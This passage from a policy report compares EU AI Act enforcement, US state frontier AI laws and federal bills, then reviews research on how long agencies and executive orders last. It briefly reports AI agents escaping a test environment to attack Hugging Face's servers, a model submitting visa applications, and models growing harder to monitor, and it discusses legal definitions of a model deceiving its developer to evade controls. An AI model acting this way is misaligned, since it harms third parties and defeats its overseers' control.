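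In October the inquiry narrowed to the hacking incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, met the expert panel on 9 October and later confirmed an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation immediately raised doubts about whether the Act covers a model under test, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official said that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but would do so once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes with the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

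The AI Act's text offers some support to both sides. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that has reached another company's servers is certainly operating in the real world, though legislators wrote that phrase with planned trials in mind. The argument for exemption is much weaker when the model being tested is also on sale in the EU, because its developer already has duties there.

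Under the official's reading, the Commission could act after an escape, and the threat of a fine could make developers more careful in testing. But for an unreleased model, the duty to reduce risk would start only after the developer's precautions had failed. The Act reaches further into development than a medical or banking regulator could, but on this reading it leaves the most dangerous internal tests largely to the developer.

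By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In June the White House took only hours to force two Anthropic models off the market, while the AI Office was still collecting facts four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The slower procedure benefits the companies in some ways, because they know the legal basis of the questions and can challenge a penalty in court.

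The Future Society and other groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, want the office to go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they asked EU leaders to back full enforcement, including model evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, a developer that underestimates its training compute might escape the duties for systemic risk, and the office would have to learn of it from a whistleblower.

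The new bans took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission also used the Digital Services Act on 2 December to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep "nudification" apps off their services. The Commission's guidelines on what the bans cover were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

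## US frontier AI statutes: the state laws and the bills in Congress

American states have started by regulating the few companies that build the largest models, whereas the EU covered nearly every kind of AI in one statute. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law since September 2025, while Congress has passed none.

### One text in three states

California's legislature first tried to regulate frontier AI in 2024 with SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and then asked a group of experts for advice, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, introduced SB 53 in January 2025. It became law 265 days later, on 29 September.

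SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. A developer that uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the first training run and 4 × 10²⁵ for later training therefore crosses the line, at 1.1 × 10²⁶. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must:

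- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year
- publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, normally every three months.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

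The duty on internal use covers models that no customer has seen, which hardly any sectoral regulator can oversee. But the state receives only a summary of the developer's own assessment, and the developer may replace the default schedule for sending it with another reasonable one.

SB 53 leaves safety standards to developers. Each developer decides in its own framework which capabilities would be too dangerous and what it would do about them, and the state can penalise it for breaking that framework. A developer that promises a lot therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that promises little. Publishing the frameworks partly remedies this, because researchers and legislators can compare them and criticise weak ones. The legislature noted that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, which may help explain why the state Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to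 0.

New York's legislature had written a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports, and signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendment replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois followed with SB 315 in early July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State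 Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | Early July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
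| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | A state agency and the attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
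| Who can sue for that penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| How the law stays current | Yearly advice to legislators on definitions | Yearly recommendations, plus rulemaking | Yearly recommendations |

### What New York and Illinois added

New York's main addition is an office within the state's financial regulator that can make rules, including further reporting duties, without waiting for the legislature. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to share the cost of running the office. Because these fees are compulsory, the office avoids the funding problem that a voluntary AI version of FINRA would have.

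A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement before it can develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so this requirement is not really a licence. If a company doesn't file a statement, the office can fine it $1,000 a day, plus any fees it owes.

Illinois's main addition is a requirement that an independent auditor check each year whether a large developer is complying with the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law sets detailed requirements on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the audit report. The developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

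An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required yearly audits, starting in 2030. The delay was meant to give the auditing industry, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* called nascent, time to grow. Legislators dropped the audits before the bill passed. Illinois included them and set the start date two years earlier, so there may be few qualified auditors when the requirement takes effect. The White House accord also calls for outside auditors, which could help the industry grow sooner.

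California's SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, though only for employees whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine also credits Illinois with going beyond California by requiring the same three things. New York's law doesn't protect whistleblowers.

### What counts as an incident

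New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but the two states share a narrow definition of what a developer has to report. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. Deception counts if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

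If the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, OpenAI would clearly have had to report it under these definitions only if its agents had deceived the company to evade its controls. OpenAI could dispute whether they had, and whether any deception had raised the risk of a catastrophe. The visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted would almost certainly not count as reportable incidents, although the voluntary federal practices cover them. A 72-hour deadline is therefore of limited use until legislators widen the definition.

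Outsiders cannot easily learn how the reporting duty has worked in California, because the state exempts incident reports from its public-records law. California's Office of Emergency Services must give legislators anonymised, aggregated information about incidents every year from January 2027, and New York's office must do the same from January 2028.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. If a developer earns $20 billion a year, California's maximum of $1 million equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU AI Act's maximum of 3% of turnover would be 600 times as much. But a state could sue over several violations, and a public lawsuit over safety might cost a developer more in lost business than in fines.

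In California and New York, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is part of the statute, so changing it takes a new law. The European Commission, by contrast, can change the EU's threshold without one. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

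### Private certifiers with public authority

Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump administration on AI, thinks any threshold based on the model will quickly become outdated. Developers update their models almost weekly, and a threshold that covers only frontier companies today will soon cover much smaller ones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes regulating the company as a whole, including its internal models and research practices.

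Under the proposal, government authorises and oversees several private bodies, each of which can certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. Joining is voluntary, but a certified developer gains protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. Hassabis wants one AI version of FINRA, but Ball wants several bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, because nobody yet knows which approach works best.

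The protection matters because, in Ball's view, America's default system for governing frontier AI is tort law, which lets victims of wrongful harm sue for compensation. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a telephone, and Ball argues that AI will become a similarly basic technology. Courts often ask whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm, but people can misuse intelligence in so many ways that almost any harm might seem foreseeable. The first real safety standards would then come from judges and juries without special expertise, in whatever order the cases arrived. Ball adds that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

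These are good reasons to doubt that lawsuits alone can govern AI, but the comparison with telephones doesn't by itself justify immunity. Ball acknowledges that many of the industries with this immunity are among the most heavily regulated in the country. Certification would have to be demanding enough to make up for the lawsuits it prevents. But competing certifiers have an incentive to be lenient, because developers choose among them. Ball relies on government oversight and further safeguards to prevent a "race to the bottom". The government would still need enough experts to recognise a lenient certifier, and the FAA had too few when it oversaw Boeing.

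Developers that expect few lawsuits would also gain little from certification, so they would have little incentive to join. If many did join, victims would bear the losses. For example, if an anonymous hacker used a certified model to steal someone's savings, the victim could sue only the hacker.

Certification would not protect a developer from liability for its own accidents. Ball gives the example of an OpenAI model that escapes from a secure test and starts defrauding strangers, and says the company could and probably should be liable. The attack on Hugging Face a year later closely resembled this example.

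Illinois also relies on private experts, but its audits are compulsory for large developers. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Utah legislators are considering the same requirement and worry about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. At the event Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said lawmakers first have to define what an audit measures and against which standard. Otherwise an auditor can check little more than whether a company follows the framework it wrote for itself.

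### The federal bills

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require large developers to publish safety frameworks much like those California requires, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

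Obernolte and Trahan also wrote the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Its strongest provision, described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would let the secretary of commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover dangerous tests inside a company, which the EU's AI Office apparently cannot regulate until a model escapes. It would also give the government a clearer legal basis than it had for its June letter to Anthropic. But if the bill uses the June draft's definition of catastrophic risk, which is close to California's, an attack as limited as the one on Hugging Face might not justify an order.

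In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. It would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these terms from Reuters, whose sources were aides and others close to the talks. In mid-September the senators had published no text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

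| Proposal | Who would gain power | Main power or task | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of commerce | Suspend or restrict a model in an emergency | In the House, with a redraft under way |
| Senate draft | Federal government, with the details unsettled | Block the release of unsafe models | No published text by mid-September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | Order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Planned for the new Congress |
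| SAFE AI Act | NIST | Lead the testing and verification of models | Part of a framework from Senator Mark Warner |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal agency | Protect the public from AI risks, with advanced development paused until it exists | In both houses |

These proposals would put different bodies in charge, each with its own strengths and weaknesses. NIST has technical staff but little experience giving companies orders. A cabinet secretary can act within hours but answers to a president who may want the model released or dislike the company that built it. A new agency could combine expertise with legal force, but Congress would have to create and staff it first.

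Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes by the end of November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her version expands incident reporting. It also adds disclosure and audit duties for developers whose AI does most of the work of creating its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Her other main change concerns the states.

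### A floor or a ceiling

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers, except in laws that protect children. Those duties are the core of all three state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that stricter state laws would survive under the redraft Trahan summarized on 19 November. If Congress adopted a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, the original bill would replace New York's 72-hour rule with it, while the redraft would keep the 72-hour rule and raise the standard only in states with weaker rules or none.

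The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter protesting it. One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate in December, Keith reports. METR's time horizon would double about 12 times in three years if the recent trend continued. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn today's minimum protections into a maximum and stop states from dealing with new harms.

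Schruers argued that companies operating nationwide need one consistent standard. States may define AI products differently, and some online safety laws require age checks while restricting the personal data companies would use for those checks. He said the cost is hardest on smaller businesses, which may withdraw from some states. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) partly supports him, describing New York's law as another unique state standard even though it draws on California's.

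The industry's argument is weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general. A developer can meet all three states' ordinary reporting deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and the heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The duplication is modest, mainly separate filings, fees and officials to deal with.

The states have also prepared for a federal standard. California and New York can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own. Illinois extends this to risk mitigation and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A strong federal law could therefore remove much duplicated work without overriding state law. California's legislators evidently value uniformity too, since SB 53 bars the state's cities and counties from writing new rules on frontier developers'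 catastrophic risks.

The White House has opposed state laws directly as well as through its December 2025 executive order. Fiefia's bill would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers, and it passed a Utah House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the administration called the bill "unfixable" in a letter to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate, and it later failed in that chamber. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce the bill. Illinois passed its law despite the executive order, so federal pressure seems to have mattered more where the president's party was in charge.

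### Congress after the midterm elections

Democrats won control of both houses in November 2026, with at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. Those majorities are enough to investigate AI companies but not to legislate alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need two-thirds of each house, or about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

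A compromise with the president might leave out the hardest subject, a power to stop a model. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats align their bills with the legislative framework the White House published in March. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), that framework covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and public education. Those subjects would be easier to agree on.

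Committees also slow the work, because AI touches commerce, security, intelligence and labour, and each committee's chair has a reason to keep a share of the subject. Lau and colleagues note that Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI in October, but some incoming chairs then lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on the idea. A bill's choice of agency affects this rivalry, because empowering the commerce secretary gives work to different committees than empowering the homeland security secretary.

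Fiefia doubted in December that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, as did Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Schruers expected some progress but questioned how much. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits, was more hopeful. She told the Associated Press that public interest and the spread of state laws had created "real dealmaking potential".

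The states have shown that a legislature can pass a frontier AI law in less than a year and that others can then follow quickly, as Illinois did just over nine months after California. But much of what SB 53 requires was already common practice among the major developers, and states that copy a law also copy its gaps, such as the narrow definition of an incident. Neither California's statute nor New York's lets an official stop a dangerous model. Congress is debating that power, so it is slower partly because its task is harder. That doesn't fully explain the delay, since Congress has also failed for nine years to pass a law on automated vehicles.

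The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The current Congress ends two days later, and any bill it has not passed must be reintroduced in the next one.

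## How long agencies, executive orders and statutes last

The New York and Illinois laws will do little good if later legislators repeal them or cut the budgets of the offices that enforce them. Political scientists have measured how long American agencies, executive orders and statutes last, mostly at the federal level. Their main method comes from medicine, where researchers follow each patient until the patient dies or the study ends.

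### Are agencies immortal?

Scholars long believed that government agencies hardly ever die. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that only 27 (about 15%) of the agencies in federal executive departments in 1923 had disappeared by 1973.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached almost the opposite conclusion, finding that 251 of the 426 agencies the government created between 1946 and 1997 had ceased to exist by the end of 1997. He compiled his list from the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of defunct bodies. The list ranges from cabinet departments to large offices and excludes purely advisory bodies.

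Lewis's abstract gives the share of agencies that no longer existed as 62%, but his counts, 251 of 426, give 59%. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his study, also gives 59%. The 62% is probably a slip. Lewis also wrote that 38% of the agencies still existed, which is consistent with 62%, but his counts give 41%. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), he restated the count as 250 of 423, again 59%, but kept the 38% in a footnote.

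Kaufman found so few deaths largely because he compared only two dates, 1923 and 1973, and missed the many agencies created and closed in between. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, traced 63 federal bodies from Franklin Roosevelt's first term and found that 54% lasted no more than 12 years. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments. Many of those he included performed core functions of the state, which governments seldom give up.

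The death rate also depends on what counts as a death. Lewis counted an agency as dead if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone did not count, so the AI Safety Institute's renaming as CAISI would not by itself have been a death. Other agencies almost always took over a dead agency's work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions. The 59% therefore measures how often organisations end, which is much more often than the government gives up a task.

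### Reading a hazard rate

An agency that was alive in 1997 may have closed in 1998 or may still exist, so averaging the known lifespans would mislead. Survival analysis deals with these unfinished lives through the hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then. If *T* is the agency's lifetime, the hazard at age *t* is

h(t) = lim(Δt→0) P(t ≤ T < t + Δt | T ≥ t) / Δt

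Lewis used a Cox model, in which each characteristic of an agency or its political situation multiplies a baseline hazard h₀(t):

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

For a yes-or-no characteristic, *x* is 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. Lewis estimates a β of 0.52 for an "unfriendly" president, meaning one from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. Since exp(0.52) is about 1.68, an unfriendly president raises the hazard by about 68%. (Lewis gives 67%, presumably from an unrounded estimate.) For creation by statute, β is −0.73, and exp(−0.73) is about 0.48, so an agency created by statute has about half the hazard of one that the executive created on its own.

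Suppose an agency without a statute has a 5% chance of ending each year under a friendly president. The 5% is hypothetical, but the multipliers come from Lewis.

| Agency | Multiplier | Yearly chance of ending | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statute, friendly president | 1 | 5.0% | 60% |
| No statute, unfriendly president | 1.68 | 8.4% | 42% |
| Statute, friendly president | 0.48 | 2.4% | 78% |
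| Statute, unfriendly president | 0.81 | 4.1% | 66% |

In this example, an agency with a statute is safer under an unfriendly president than an agency without one is under a friendly president. But Congress may mostly pass statutes for agencies that already have wide support. If so, some of the difference in safety would come from that support rather than the statute.

In Lewis's data, agencies were terminated at about twice the rate when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when the parties shared power. The rate was highest for agencies created under one party's full control and later inherited by the other party with full control. A new majority in the House made little difference by itself. From January 2027 a Republican president will face a Democratic Congress, the kind of divided government under which agencies were safer.

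### Protection from the president

In a 2004 study, Lewis found that agencies tended to last longer if Congress limited the president's control over them in any of three ways: giving their heads fixed terms, limiting how many of those heads could come from one party, or letting the agency bypass the usual White House budget review. He estimated that an agency outside ordinary budget review had close to a 60% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 20% for other agencies. The chance was about 35% for agencies with fixed terms and 25% for those without.

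Lewis's explanation is that Congress's preferences change more slowly than the presidency's. An agency the president cannot easily redirect stays closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close it. He had to assume this link because no measure of policy covered all agencies. His fifty-year figures are extrapolations, since only agencies created in 1946 and 1947 could have reached that age by 1997.

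Congress can close an agency even if it is protected from the president. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised legislators on science and technology, had its own statute and was outside White House budget review. After Republicans took control of Congress, they closed the office in 1995 by ending its funding. Congress never repealed the office's 1972 statute, which is still law three decades after the closure.

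The New Deal bodies make the case for such protections less clear. Boin and colleagues found that being run by a board raised a body's risk of closure for about its first six and a half years and lowered it afterwards. Distance from the president's own offices and the cabinet departments lowered the risk until a body was about 14 years old and raised it afterwards. A planned closing date had no detectable effect. Of the bodies that closed, 83% did so under a Democratic president and Congress, although Democrats had created them. Some were relief agencies that lost their purpose when mass unemployment ended. This is a small group from one unusual period, but it shows that an agency's own supporters may close it.

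### Does adapting help an agency survive?

Kaufman suspected that agencies survive by adapting. *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 142 independent federal agencies between 1933 and 2011, of which 74 had ended. It counted an agency as adapting when its mission statement in the *Government Manual* changed. Forty-two agencies never changed their statements, and 13 changed them at least 20 times.

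Changing its mission made no clear difference overall to an agency's survival, but the timing of the change mattered. Agencies that changed their mission a year before Congress passed a law affecting them had more than seven times the usual risk of being terminated. For those that did so two years after such a law, the risk was about 88% lower. Boin and colleagues conclude that an agency may be safest if it waits for a clear order from the legislature before changing its mission.

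The risk of closure may cause some of the early mission changes, rather than the other way around, because managers who hear that Congress plans to close their agency have a good reason to rewrite its mission. The estimate also rests on few cases, since these early changes occurred in only about 1% of the yearly observations. A new mission statement also doesn't prove that the staff do anything differently.

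Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who wants regulators to anticipate AI. An agency that waits for Congress may last longer but leave the public unprotected in the meantime. Officials who act early can lose the whole scheme, as the SEC did with its rule on predictive technology and the FDA did with Pre-Cert. Neither agency was at risk of closing, but such failures could make later officials more cautious.

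### Executive orders and statutes

New presidents often revoke some of their predecessors' executive orders. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, and Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009. Biden's order on frontier AI lasted less than fifteen months. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, applied survival analysis to orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She found that how long an order lasts depends on its own features and on the later political climate.

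Yet about three-quarters of all executive orders have never been revoked. *Executive action that lasts*, which extends Thrower's data to 2021, also finds that most are never formally revoked. This survival rate can't fairly be compared with that of Lewis's agencies, only 41% of which survived, because many old orders did their job long ago and nobody has bothered to remove them. Many revocations, too, only clear away orders that no longer affect anybody. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, which his White House described as obsolete or inactive. They make up about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's data, and her main results are weaker without them.

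Executive orders with immediate consequences for government property or staff, such as releasing or moving them, are about nine percentage points less likely to be revoked, according to *Executive action that lasts*. No successor can reverse a president's release of secret documents, for instance. The reporting duty Biden imposed on developers, by contrast, depended on them continuing to send reports.

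A president's action can also strengthen an interest group, which then makes the policy harder to reverse. *Persistent unilateral action* shows this with a formal model rather than a count of cases, but it could apply to the White House accord on AI. If the accord creates a profitable business in auditing frontier developers, the auditors will have a reason to lobby for keeping the audits.

Researchers usually judge how long statutes last by when Congress amends them. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan linked the stability of major American laws to the politics when Congress passed them and afterwards. But one amendment can weaken some parts of a law and strengthen others, as the EU's Digital Omnibus did. A law may also go unamended because it is well designed or because legislators have neglected it. Amending a law is very different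 from closing an agency. Researchers can't rank agencies, orders and statutes on one scale of durability because they measure a different event for each.

### Why White House regulatory review lasted

Policy made by executive order is generally easy to undo, and regulatory review is the main exception. Before publishing a significant rule, an agency sends the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a part of the White House budget office that examines the rule's costs and benefits. Reagan ordered this review in 1981. In 1993, Clinton replaced Reagan's order with one that kept the review but concentrated it on the most important rules. Later presidents of both parties changed the details but kept the system.

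In *Beyond Structure and Process* (2018), the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige traces the practice back to Richard Nixon's "Quality of Life" reviews of environmental and safety rules in the early 1970s. He attributes its survival to staff, routine and reputation more than to any one order. By the time Reagan signed his order, budget officials had experience judging rules and agencies were used to sending them drafts. A new president could use the system immediately, and abolishing it would have meant giving up a way to control the agencies.

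Rudalevige's later book, *By Executive Order*, stresses how much career officials contribute to executive orders. In a review for Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Thrower takes up his suggestion that the way officials draft an order may affect how long it lasts, and treats this as a subject for future research.

OIRA rests on both statute and executive orders. Congress created the office in the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which also gave it the power over information requests that kept the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot to nine companies. Its review of rules rests on executive orders. Every president also benefits from control over agencies, but a president who wants fewer rules has no similar reason to keep a reporting duty on AI developers.

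### Independence and capacity since 2025

*Trump v. Slaughter* removed much of the protection that fixed terms gave agency heads. Mint's *US Supreme Court backs Trump's firing of FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter* reports that Slaughter's term was due to run until 2029. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that such officials "exercise the president's power, not their own", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, called it "a power unknown even to the English Crown".

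On the same day, the Court refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, while her case continued. Mint reports that the justices pointed to the central bank's "unique historical tradition". The Federal Reserve may therefore keep an independence that other financial regulators lose. Trump had already reduced that independence in February 2025, when he ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to OIRA. The order covered the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks but not its monetary policy.

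It is hard to predict whether this will lengthen or shorten the lives of agencies. A president who can direct an agency has less reason to abolish it. But if Lewis is right that Congress protects agencies whose policies are close to its own preferences, agencies that follow the president will have weaker support in Congress. Either way, agency policies will probably change more often. A company could face an active AI regulator under one president and a passive one under the next, even if the agency and its statute stay the same.

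The closures and staff cuts of 2025 also raise doubts about how much a statute protects an agency. Lewis noted a serious attempt to abolish the Agency for International Development in 2001. The agency survived, but the Trump administration ended its operations on 1 July 2025 and moved the remaining programmes to the State Department. Congress had recognised the agency in a 1998 statute and had not voted to abolish it. In March 2025 the Department of Education announced that it would cut its staff from about 4,100 to about 2,200. The Supreme Court let the dismissals go ahead that July while a lawsuit continued.

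A researcher using Lewis's method would probably count the first agency as dead and the Department of Education as alive, however little the department could still do. Two cases don't overturn averages from more than 400 agencies, but they show that a president can remove much of an agency's capacity without Congress first changing the law. Lewis's measure of survival cannot capture this.

Cutting agencies' capacity also hurts presidents. In *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (2025), the legal scholar Nicholas Bednar argues that presidents need capable agencies to carry out their policies. *Slaughter* makes it easier for a president to give a regulator orders, but the regulator still needs engineers who can examine a frontier model. If an administration has dismissed its experts, the agency may be unable to do what the administration wants, even when the administration fully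 controls it.

### Survival without adaptation

Survival studies also cannot detect drift. The Coordinated Framework for biotechnology counts as a success by this measure because it has lasted forty years, even though USDA has returned to its 1987 approach. To measure adaptation, researchers would have to check every few years whether an agency's rules still cover the main sources of risk, which is much harder than looking up when the agency closed in a government directory.
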